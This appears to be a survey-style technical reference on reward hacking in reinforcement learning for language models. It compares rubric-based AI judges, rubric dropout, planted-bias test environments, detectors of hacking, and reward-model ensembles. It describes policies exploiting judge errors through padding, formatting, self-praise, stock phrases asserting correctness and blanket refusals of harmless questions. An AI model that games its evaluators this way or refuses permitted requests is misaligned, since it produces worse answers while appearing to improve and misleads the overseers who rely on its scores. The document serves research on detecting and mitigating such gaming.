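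In the real runs, the rate under the weak judge rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the new credit in both fields was for criteria that all three panel members judged unmet. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

The rate can rise even if wrong credits don't become more common. Suppose that between each checkpoint and the next, the judge wrongly credits new criteria whose weights total 20. If the policy also earns 30 in genuine new credit, the rate is 40%. If it later earns only 10, the rate rises to 67%. Since the panel's score stopped rising, a drop in genuine gains probably explains part of the increase. But it can't explain why the proxy's score kept rising after the panel's had peaked. That requires the policy to gain wrongly credited criteria faster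 than it loses them.

### Three types of judging error

The training judge gave 53,447 wrong credits across the four runs, by the panel's standard. For each one, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the criterion and the training judge's and the panel's explanations, and asked it to describe in one sentence what the training judge had failed to enforce. They then grouped the descriptions into three types.

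In 36% of cases, the judge gave full credit when the response met only part of a compound criterion, as it would if an answer said how long to ice an ankle but not how often. In 35%, the judge treated something implied as stated, for instance by crediting an explanation when the response contained only a recommendation. In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted a related concept or a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim.

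The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. A better judge apparently makes fewer errors of the same types. However, the classification couldn't reveal cases where the panel was wrong, because GPT-5.4 was told that the training judge had been fooled and was itself one of the panel members that had rejected the criterion.

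### Checks from outside the panel

The researchers also tested the medical policies on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. A different model, GPT-4.1, graded the responses.

| Step | Panel's score, weak judge | HealthBench, weak judge | HealthBench, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
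| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

For the first 200 steps, the weak judge was almost as useful as the strong one. After that, the policy trained with the weak judge lost about a fifth of its gain on HealthBench. (The paper reports a 25% loss, but its scores give 19%.) The decline was small, but all five later checkpoints scored below the peak. The final policy still scored well above the starting model, so the harm was mostly that it stopped improving. HealthBench also grades by rubric, and judges who compared medical answers without a rubric preferred the starting model even to the policy trained with the strong judge.

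The panel also needs checking, so the researchers compared its grades with those of medical and science experts, who had graded about 3,200 criteria in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to accuracy on criteria the experts passed and on criteria they failed. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both fields, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

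The strong training judge therefore matched the experts about as well as the panel members did. When it credits a criterion that the panel rejects, the panel may be wrong, so some of the 15% to 28% exploitation measured under this judge may not be exploitation. The researchers call their rates lower bounds because a credit counts as exploitation only if every panel member rejects it. But the panel's unanimous rejections matched the experts no better than single members' verdicts did, with scores of 80 to 81, so the rates could also be too high. The difference between the two training judges is more reliable, because the same panel graded all the runs. Another limitation is that the comparison with experts used answers from older GPT-4 models, which had not been trained to satisfy a rubric.

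### A signal that needs no second judge

Running three frontier judges at every checkpoint is expensive, so the researchers propose the *self-internalization gap*, which is computed from the policy alone. It measures how differently the policy writes when it can read the rubric, whereas the gap in the rest of this reference compares two evaluators.

For each test prompt, the researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten responses. They then compute how probable the policy finds each response with the rubric in view and without it. If $\ell^{\text{cond}}$ is the average log-probability per token with the rubric and $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ the average without it, the measure is

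$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left(\ell^{\text{prompt}} - \ell^{\text{cond}}\right)$$

over all responses. If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.25 without it, $\Delta$ is $\log 0.5$, or about −0.69. As training teaches the policy to write what the rubric asks for without being shown it, $\Delta$ moves towards zero.

The measure depends on the rubric-guided responses being good. Before any training, the panel gave the medical model's responses an average of 0.75 when the model could read the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with the weak judge raised the average without the rubric to 0.38 at best. So the model could already satisfy most of the criteria when it could read them, and training taught it to do only a little of this without the rubric. The panel's score for the rubric-guided responses never fell below its starting level during the weak-judge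 runs, so $\Delta$ can't have improved because those responses got worse.

Within each of the four runs, $\Delta$ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. In the medical runs with the weak judge, the researchers also tried policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. At all three sizes, stopping where $\Delta$ peaked would have lowered the panel score by at most 0.13%, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping where the proxy's score peaked.

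Two curves that both rise early and flatten later will easily correlate within a run. The agreement between the peaks is stronger evidence, but it comes from six runs in one model family. The measure also can't detect anything the rubric leaves out, because its target is a response written to satisfy that rubric. If a policy padded its answers when given the rubric, and then learned to pad them without it, it would appear to improve.

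### Two judges on unfamiliar prompts

The panel's test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for divergence on prompts from different collections. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical or science prompts and tested them on the hardest part of HealthBench or on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. Every 20 steps, two judges graded the same responses. GPT-4o-mini gave the proxy score, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much per token, gave the gold score.

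In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter policy, both scores rose until the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240. The gold score then declined while the proxy's score kept climbing to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. In science, the gold score dropped much further, from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall using reward models instead of rubrics and AI judges.

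The study is only a partial replication of the panel's results. It also comes largely from Scale AI and uses the same weak judge and source of training rubrics, but its policy, test prompts and held-out judge are different.

### Whether a biased judge could make the curves part

Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge cannot create or remove the divergence, because it shifts that judge's whole curve up or down by the same amount. They are right if the shift is constant, since the gap between the curves then changes by the same amount at every step.

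Judges that grade criteria can also have fixed error rates, which don't produce a constant shift. Suppose that a judge credits a fraction $a$ of the criteria that a response fails and misses a fraction $b$ of those it meets. If the response really meets a fraction $q$ of its criteria, the judge's average score is

$$a(1-q) + (1-b)q = a + (1-a-b)\,q$$

If the proxy is perfect and the gold judge misses 30% of the criteria that responses meet, the gold score is $0.7q$. As quality $q$ rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the gap doubles from 0.12 to 0.24 without any reward hacking, so the medical gap's growth from 29 to 44 points is weak evidence of hacking by itself. The fall in the gold score is much stronger evidence. As long as $a + b$ is less than 1 for each judge, fixed error rates make both scores move in the same direction as quality, so one can't rise while the other falls.

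Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the argument fails if the gold judge's errors change as the policy changes. For example, true quality could stay at 0.5 while the policy's answers grow longer and more heavily formatted. If the gold judge at first misses 10% of the criteria that answers meet, and later misses 30% because the relevant sentence is harder to find, its score drops from 0.45 to 0.35. The score from a proxy that rewards formatting would rise over the same period, so the two scores would diverge even though the answers had not become worse.

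Yang and colleagues examined individual criteria at step 600. In the medical run, the two judges disagreed on 44% of all the criteria they graded. The proxy alone gave credit on 41.5% of all criteria, and the gold judge alone gave credit on 2.5%. Yang and colleagues interpret this as systematic over-crediting by the proxy. However, an overly strict gold judge would produce the same pattern, so the asymmetry doesn't show which judge is wrong.

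The policy's text is better evidence, because a reader can confirm that the answers are poor without relying on the gold judge. Late in training, the responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. In science, every late response also ran to the maximum length, which suggests that part of the collapse there came from runaway length, a cruder failure than learning a judge's subtle preferences. For the medical result, GPT-4.1's scores on HealthBench also fell after training with the same weak judge, which gives some further support. Changing grader errors could explain both declines only if they affected both graders.

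### Rubric dropout

Yang and colleagues mainly set out to test a way of reducing the divergence. Many rubrics repeat generic criteria, such as one that asks for a well-organized answer. A policy can satisfy this criterion by opening every response with a bulleted summary, and with a fixed rubric it earns credit for the summary at every training step. Their method, rubric dropout, removes a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at each step, keeping at least three. The summary then earns credit only when its criterion remains.

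The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Dropout therefore has to remove the same criteria for every response to a prompt, or their scores would not be comparable. Averaged over many random draws, dropout only shrinks the difference between a response's score and the group average by a constant factor, which GRPO's rescaling cancels. Its remaining effect is to add noise, which is greatest for responses whose advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion. The researchers offer this as an intuition for why dropout might work, but don't claim to have established the mechanism.

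The averages below are for the 8-billion-parameter policy over steps 400 to 600. The gold score is in percent, and the gap is in percentage points.

| Share of criteria dropped | Medical gold score | Medical gap | Science gold score | Science gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.3 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 38.7 | 56.8 | 29.9 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 38.4 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. With half the criteria dropped, the science gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The peaks were similar, so a developer who could identify the best checkpoint would gain little from dropout. The score on the training prompts was between 94% and 98% in all six runs, so a developer could hardly have detected these differences from it.

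The smaller medical effects may be chance. Nearly every configuration was run only once, but the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with half the criteria dropped. Those two runs had average gold scores of 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for the run without dropout. The paper's main comparison uses the better run and reports a gain of 3.0 points, but the other run showed no gain. The two identical setups differed by about three points, which is more than the medical gain at 8 billion parameters. The science gain of 7 points is less likely to be chance. For the smallest medical policy, dropping half the criteria left the gold score unchanged and widened the gap from 50.0 to 52.5 points.

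The same caution applies to a refinement called block dropout, which removes similar criteria together so that a near-duplicate can't keep rewarding the same shortcut. It beat ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points of gold score. The largest gain, for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, is measured against the worse of two ordinary dropout runs, and neither block dropout run beat the better one.

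### Planted biases with a known onset

With ordinary judges, nobody knows exactly when hacking begins or which preference the policy is exploiting. CHERRL, the test environment presented in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solves this by planting one preference in the reward. An AI judge first grades the response against its rubric, which gives the clean score. A second judge looks for a particular feature, and the training reward is

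$$\text{reward} = \text{clean score} + \alpha\, b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments $\alpha$ was 0.5.

The clean score supplies part of the training signal, so it is not a held-out evaluation. A policy can exploit the clean judge's own errors, and the reward and the clean score will then rise together. The setup does measure the planted bias exactly, because the difference between the reward and the clean score is always half the share of responses that contain the feature. A difference of 0.1 means 20% of responses have it.

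The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with four planted preferences, for certain words, a reassuring tone, self-praise or a three-part format. They tested each preference on medical prompts from HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and hacking emerged in six of the eight runs. They dated its onset to the step at which the average difference reached a threshold and the preferred feature was also common among the highest-scoring responses. To limit the influence of any one threshold, they tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent result.

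| Planted preference | Training prompts | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Tone | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |

The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps, before hacking began. It divides the odds that a successful response contains the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful responses. Self-praise had the lowest odds ratios and took by far the longest to emerge.

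The covariance formula for a single training step makes sense of this. If a share $p$ of responses contain the feature, the pressure towards it is proportional to

$$\text{Cov}(b, \text{clean score}) + \alpha\, p(1-p)$$

When the feature tends to accompany failure, the first term is negative and works against the bonus. The second term is tiny when the feature is rare. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it is 0.005 for a feature in 1% of responses and 0.125 for one in half of them. The researchers also tentatively attribute the two runs without hacking (a reassuring tone on VerInstruct and the three-part format on HealthBench) to the rarity of those features. A held-out comparison early in training could therefore look normal even if the judge has a serious flaw that the policy's responses have not yet triggered.

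In five of the six runs, the feature's prevalence rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps of when hacking started. The exception was the three-part format, which Qwen3-4B produced only 66% of the time even when explicitly asked for it.

Separate benchmarks confirmed that the planted biases did harm. The starting model scored 31.7 on IFBench, a test of instruction following. Training on VerInstruct raised this to 33.3 with the clean reward and lowered it to 23.7 with the self-praise bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares pairs of answers, the self-praising model scored higher than the cleanly trained one, 10.5 to 8.5. The researchers suspect that the learned habits appeal to that judge too.

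Because the onset is known, CHERRL can also test detectors that work without a second judge. The researchers built an AI agent that reads the prompts, responses and overall rewards from a run, compares early and late checkpoints, and narrows down when a suspicious habit appeared. Its best version misplaced the onset by a total of 120 steps over the six runs. The format run accounted for 82 of those steps, and the habit spread so gradually there that the reference onset itself ranges from step 301 to 443. Simpler monitors that judged 16 checkpoints separately missed the hacking in three runs, even when they were given the reward. All six test runs contained hacking, so the results don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

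### Rewards for answers about images

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images. The rewards were mostly fixed rules, and the held-out evaluator was a large AI judge, Qwen3-VL-235B. In the main task, the model had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. The simplest reward detected refusals by their wording and never checked the content of an answer. A refusal earned 3 points on a risky question and lost 1.5 on a harmless one, and an answer earned the exact opposite.

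With these numbers, if a policy assigns probability $p$ to a question being risky, refusing scores better on average than answering whenever $6p > 3(1-p)$, that is, when $p$ exceeds one third. In the basic training set, 36% of the questions were risky, so a policy that couldn't tell risky questions from the others would score best by refusing everything.

The held-out judge classified 42.6% of the 2-billion-parameter policy's responses as reward hacking under this rule, mostly for needless or formulaic refusals. The share was 18.3% at 32 billion parameters. But the judge still rated 54.9% of the largest policy's responses lower than those from before reinforcement learning. Adding a reward for words that also appear in a reference answer reduced the hacking share to 25.5% for the smallest policy and 11.9% for the largest, and the average rating improved at every size.

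The researchers conclude that training creates new failures rather than only leaving old ones in place. Their main evidence is the newly rewarded failure rate. This is the share of the trained model's responses that the judge classifies as hacking, among prompts where the trained model earns a higher reward than the starting model. In several settings, this rate was higher than the share over all prompts. The rate counts these responses whether or not the starting model also failed on the same prompt, so it can't show that a failure is new. The lower ratings under the simplest reward support the conclusion more directly.

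The held-out judge also belongs to the same Qwen3-VL family as the policies it evaluates, and another Qwen model wrote the reference answers it consults. Its instructions list unnecessary and formulaic refusals as signs of hacking, so they directed it to the failures that the simplest reward encouraged. No people graded the responses.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether a reward should check what a response says about the image. When a keyword match checked this, the hacking share rose at all four policy sizes, by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points. With only 320 test questions, each increase could be due to chance, though their consistent direction is some evidence of a real effect. On a separate task about charts, with an AI judge as the checker, the hacking share fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. The researchers attribute the opposite results to the reliability of the checker, but the task also changed.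 The same model, Qwen3-VL-235B, supplied this reward and served as the evaluator, so the drop may partly reflect the policy learning to satisfy that judge.

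## What disagreement between reward models shows, and what ensembles leave unsolved

Two reward models can do equally well on a test set and still score a trained policy's outputs very differently, which researchers call *underspecification*. This happens because the test responses resemble those in the training data, while reinforcement learning moves the policy away from such responses. If the training data contain few bulleted lists, for example, they hardly constrain how a reward model scores a list, so its scores for lists depend on chance factors in training, such as the random starting values of its parameters.

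A developer can hold out a second reward model and treat its disagreement with the training reward as a warning. Alternatively, the developer can combine several reward models into an *ensemble* and train the policy on the combined score, hoping that their errors cancel out.

### Twenty-five reward models with the same accuracy

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much such reward models disagree. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task.

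The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, continuing conversations as a helpful assistant (using preference data from Bai and colleagues), and summarizing news articles without contradicting them. For the news task, the reward models learned from labelled examples of whether one text follows from another, rather than from preference pairs.

Test accuracy barely varied. The 25 largest summarization models agreed with human preferences on 71.4% of held-out pairs on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. For the largest helpfulness models, the average was 69.2% and the standard deviation 0.6 points.

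Each reward model then chose the best of 64 summaries, and the other models scored its choices. The table gives average scores for the summarization task.

| Parameters | Before selection | Model that chose | Same pretraining | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.60 | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| 770 million | 0.79 | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| 3 billion | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

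At 3 billion parameters, selection raised the score from the reward model used for selection by 2.21 points, but raised scores from models with different pretraining by only 1.68. About 24% of the apparent gain was therefore missing from the other models' scores. This share was 20% for the smallest models and 26% for the middle size, so larger reward models did not close the gap.

A held-out evaluator with the same pretraining as the proxy would have shown less than half of this gap at every size. Eisenstein and colleagues think the earlier experiment by Bai and colleagues may have understated reward hacking because its train and test reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data. The gap Eisenstein and colleagues measured may also be too small, because all 25 of their models had the same architecture and learned from the same preference pairs.

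The reward models also often disagreed about which of 64 summaries was best. Two 3-billion-parameter models picked the same one 26% of the time when their pretraining differed and 43% of the time when they shared it. Agreement by chance would be under 2%.

Every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the researchers sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement, measured by rank correlation, fell as training went on, especially under a weak KL penalty, and was lower for pairs with different pretraining. Part of the fall may be harmless. If a trained policy's five summaries are more alike than the starting policy's, they are harder to rank, and even two good evaluators will agree less.

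A smaller comparison also suggests that good test results don't guarantee a reward model will resist overoptimization. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data and optimized against each one separately. The model with the worst validation loss showed no overoptimization, while some with better losses did.

### Rules for combining several scores

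An ensemble needs a rule for turning its members' scores into one reward. Writing $R_1, \dots, R_k$ for the scores that $k$ reward models give the same output, Coste and colleagues tested three rules:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i$$

$$R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i$$

$$R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \gamma \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\right)^2$$

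The second rule takes the lowest score. The third subtracts $\gamma$ times the variance of the members' scores, so an output loses reward when the members disagree about it. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median, and a rule that subtracts the standard deviation instead of the variance.

In the following invented example, three reward models score three answers. The first answer is sound and has a true quality of 1.0. The other two each have a true quality of 0.5. One exploits an error in a single reward model, and the other exploits an error that all three models share. The variance penalty uses $\gamma = 0.5$.

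| | Sound answer | Exploits one model | Exploits all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.4, 0.6, 2.6 | 2.4, 2.5, 2.6 |
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.20 | 2.50 |
| Median | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.50 |
| Worst case | 0.90 | 0.40 | 2.40 |
| Mean minus variance penalty | 1.00 | 0.71 | 2.50 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.92 | 0.21 | 2.42 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the sound one because a single high score is enough to raise the second answer's average. All the other rules rank the sound answer higher. But no rule helps with the third answer, which wins by a wide margin under all of them.

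Every rule except the mean also requires the members' scores to have a common zero for each prompt. Preference training fixes only the differences between scores, so one member might score every response to a prompt far higher than the others do. The worst-case rule would then never use that member's scores. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small multiple of $(r(A) + r(B))^2$ to the training loss for each pair of responses A and B, which pulls the pair's scores towards an average of zero.

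### A study in which overoptimization nearly disappeared

Coste and colleagues followed the 2022 design of Gao and colleagues, with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion. In a second version, they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between human labellers. Each ensemble had five reward models that started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same data. They differed only in the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

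They tested best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With clean labels, all three rules raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average for a single reward model, and none led to overoptimization. With noisy labels, the improvement was about 75%. Using the mean led to overoptimization in that case, but the worst-case and variance-penalized rules did not.

In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, those two rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it and barely lowered the gold score. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as strong to stop overoptimization, which held the gold score down considerably. The ensembles also remained stable when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 to 10,000 steps.

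The percentage gains seem to overstate the change in the answers. Reward-model scores have no natural zero, so a gain of 75% has no fixed meaning. The paper also compares the ensemble's answers with a single reward model's answers to the same prompts. With noisy labels and the variance penalty, the gold reward model scored the ensemble's answer higher 58% of the time under best-of-n and 63% of the time after reinforcement learning.

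One of the paper's sample prompts asks for the airport closest to Seattle. After training against a single reward model, the policy kept repeating that the airport is a major hub. The policies trained with the conservative rules avoided this, but the worst-case version placed Seattle–Tacoma airport 43 miles away and the variance-penalized version placed it 70 miles east of the city. The airport is about 14 miles south of the city. A policy with 1.4 billion parameters may not have learned the distance, but a reward that reliably penalized invented facts would have trained it to leave the distance out, so the ensembles apparently did not reliably penalize the invented distances.

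Theory also offers a case for averaging. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) connects the gold reward of a trained policy to the distance between the proxy and the gold reward on the starting policy's outputs. If that distance is small, the policy's gains on the proxy carry over to the gold reward. The paper then derives a convergence rate for an average of reward models. However, averaging can shrink the distance only where the models' errors differ, so its practical value depends on how much they differ.

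### A less favourable result with human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of a *fine-tuning ensemble* share their pretraining and differ only in the fine-tuning seed, while those of a *pretraining ensemble* are each pretrained separately. The held-out evaluator was a larger T5 reward model.

Fine-tuning and pretraining ensembles both improved best-of-n selection. When 3-billion-parameter reward models chose from 64 summaries, the evaluator preferred the chosen summary to one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a fine-tuning ensemble, and 90.0% with a pretraining ensemble. Both ensembles used the mean of their members' scores.

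Reinforcement learning produced much larger differences. The table gives the evaluator's average score on the helpfulness task when the smallest reward models supplied the reward.

| KL weight | Single reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | Pretraining ensemble, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

At the strongest KL penalty shown, the three rewards performed almost equally well. At the weakest, the single reward model and the fine-tuning ensemble had each lost nearly all their gains or fallen below where they started, and the pretraining ensemble had also passed its peak. With the 3-billion-parameter reward models, the pretraining ensemble's score was still rising at a KL weight of 0.01, where it reached 2.65, while the single model's score had slipped from 2.32 to 2.25. Pretraining diversity and larger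 reward models both delayed the decline.

The evaluator in this table was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so the researchers repeated the comparison with PaLM-2-Large, a general language model not trained on that data. PaLM-2-Large also favoured ensembles over single reward models, but its judgments showed more overoptimization in reinforcement learning, with win rates falling as the KL distance grew. A held-out evaluator trained on the same data as the reward model can therefore understate overoptimization.

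Several differences explain Coste and colleagues' more optimistic conclusion. Their labels came from the gold reward model, so any systematic preference in the labels counted as quality by definition. The proxies' remaining errors came from their small size, the limited data and the random label flips. Such errors are likely to vary between training runs, so an ensemble can reduce them. Human preference data can also contain misleading patterns, such as a link between length and approval, that every ensemble member learns.

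Coste and colleagues also never varied the pretraining, so their experiments couldn't show how many errors the ensemble members had in common. They didn't search the trained policies for exploits that the whole ensemble rewarded. Most of their policies trained for 3,000 steps, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues trained theirs for 20,000, roughly until the policies stopped changing. The steps in the two studies aren't strictly comparable, but Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a policy measured partway through training may not yet have found the highest reward available at its KL distance.

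The studies also disagree about the combination rules. Coste and colleagues found that the conservative rules worked better under label noise. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences, and the mean was usually the best rule or close to it. In their experiments, the conservative rules did slightly better only for summarization with smaller reward models, where the members' errors probably varied more.

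*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) used five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The plain mean of the judges' scores selected a correct answer for 10% of the problems, and none of five other rules did reliably better or worse. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. The full ensemble's success rate was on average 2.8 percentage points higher than a single judge's. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the test had little power to distinguish the rules. Even so, the choice of rule mattered far less than the failure of every rule to select correct answers that were available.

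### Exploits that every member rewarded

To find out what ensembles miss, Eisenstein and colleagues looked for features that became much more or less common during reinforcement learning. They found five, using reward models with 770 million parameters and a pretraining ensemble, which is the more robust kind of ensemble.

On the helpfulness task, about 8% of the responses in the preference data were formatted as lists. After training, the share was roughly 50% when the reward came from the ensemble, and also when it came from any of three of its five members. Preferred and rejected responses contained lists equally often, so the labels did not directly favour lists.

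Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length under the ensemble, as did the longest passage copied from the post. Here the data did slightly favour both traits, and training exaggerated that preference. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers. A summary with fewer claims is less likely to contradict its source, and every reward model rewarded this strategy. Ensembles helped only slightly on that task.

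A conservative rule can't correct these changes, because it lowers the reward only when the members disagree or when one of them gives a low score. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for outputs near the boundary between good and bad, but not for outputs far from the training data. On those outputs, all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction, which makes the ensemble appear confident.

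No people rated the changed outputs, so the study doesn't establish how much worse readers would have found them. Some of the lists may have been useful. The study gives stronger evidence that an ensemble of separately pretrained models didn't stop the policy from drifting far from anything the labellers had approved, and that the models disagreed too little to reveal the drift.

### Merging the members into one model

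Scoring a response with five reward models takes about five times as much computation as scoring it with one, which is a large burden when a policy generates millions of responses. Several methods are designed to give the benefits of an ensemble with less computation, but most save computation by making the members more alike.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one network three output layers, each returning its own score. With a proxy of 1.3 billion parameters, this design reached a gold score similar to that of an ensemble of three full reward models. This may mean that the three full models added little diversity.

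*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes several reward models with different settings, then averages each parameter across the models instead of averaging their scores. This produces a single reward model that takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals. Because neural networks are not linear, its score is generally not the average of the original models' scores.

*WARM* notes that fine-tuned models that share their pretraining are *linearly mode connected*, meaning that networks on the straight line between their parameters still perform well. This is why averaging their parameters works, whereas averaging those of two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless one. The method therefore can't combine models from different pretraining runs, the source of diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

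Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, create the diversity inside one model. They make eight copies of selected layers in a fine-tuned language model, which they call experts. One shared expert processes every token (a word or piece of a word), while a router sends each token to two, four or six of the other seven. After training this model on preference data, they average the experts back into one layer:

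$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_0 + (1-\alpha)\sum_{e=1}^{7} g_e\,\theta_e$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the shared expert's parameters and $\theta_e$ for those of the other experts. The weights $g_e$ sum to 1, and the researchers fit them on 1,000 preference pairs. They normally set $\alpha$ to 0.75.

The merged model scored a batch in 382 milliseconds, the same as an ordinary reward model, while an ensemble of four took 1,544. In reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model of 1.1 billion parameters, the gold score rose early and then collapsed. With a merged model of the same size, it peaked higher and then declined, but finished well above the ordinary model's. The versions with four or six active experts generally had higher gold scores than the conventional ensembles and WARM.

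An AI judge comparing the final policies found smaller differences. It preferred the six-expert version on 22.0% of prompts and a four-model ensemble with the mean rule on 17.6%, and rated the rest as ties. When it compared the four-expert version with the same ensemble, it preferred the four-expert version on 11.8% of prompts and the ensemble on 17.1%.

The baseline was also weak. Fu and Xue's ordinary reward model of this size, trained on helpfulness data from Bai and colleagues, predicted the preferred response only 44.6% of the time, worse than guessing. The best merged model reached 57.6%. Eisenstein and colleagues' smallest reward models had reached 66.7% on data from the same collection, with a fifth of the parameters but about twice as many training pairs. Merging may help poor reward models more than good ones. The gold reward model also learned from the same preference data as the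 proxies, so it could miss errors that came from that data.

### Four judges and an answer key

The experiments so far mostly used other reward models as the standard. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a policy on GSM8K, where solutions can be checked against an answer key. They give a judge a problem and a proposed solution and ask whether the answer is correct. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the judge assigns to "Yes".

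At first the policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, served as its own judge. Its accuracy rose from roughly 30% to over 90%, close to what training with the answer key achieved. When training continued far beyond that point, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer, and asserted without justification that it had to be correct.

The researchers next added three judges from other developers, Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo, whose parameters stayed fixed. With $p_j$ for the probability of "Yes" from judge $j$, the reward became

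$$r = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} \log p_j$$

The ensemble's reward curve was smoother, but as before, the reward kept climbing while accuracy on GSM8K declined. The policy had again learned stock phrases, and most of the judges accepted wrong answers that contained them.

This rule already gives a very low probability from one judge more weight than a plain average would. If three judges assign a probability of 0.99 and the fourth assigns 0.01, the plain average is about 0.75, but the average logarithm corresponds to a probability of 0.31. The rising reward therefore suggests that few judges assigned very low probabilities. The worst-case rule might still have done better, since the researchers didn't try it. The ensemble was also less independent than its size suggests, because one of the four judges was the policy itself. The other three were small by current standards.

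Giving a single judge the correct answers to a fraction of the training problems helped far more than adding three judges. When the judge had answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy remained stable throughout the extended run, and with answers to 1% it declined only slightly.

A possible reason 1% is enough is that the logarithm makes the penalty for an exposed error very large. If stock phrases raise the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99, the reward increases by about 0.1. If a judge that knows the right answer assigns a wrong one a probability of $e^{-10}$, the reward is −10. A penalty of that size on 1% of problems would roughly offset the gain on the others. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

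### Why an ensemble in the reward cannot replace a held-out evaluator

When an evaluator contributes to the reward, the policy learns to raise that evaluator's score, including by exploiting its errors. This applies to every member of an ensemble, even if each contributes only a fifth of the reward. The policy isn't trained to raise a held-out evaluator's score, but that score will still rise when the policy exploits errors the evaluator shares with the training reward.

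In the earlier noise model, where quality and error both have variance 1, a proxy score of 3 corresponds to an expected quality of 1.5. A held-out evaluator with independent errors of the same size would reveal the gap of 1.5.

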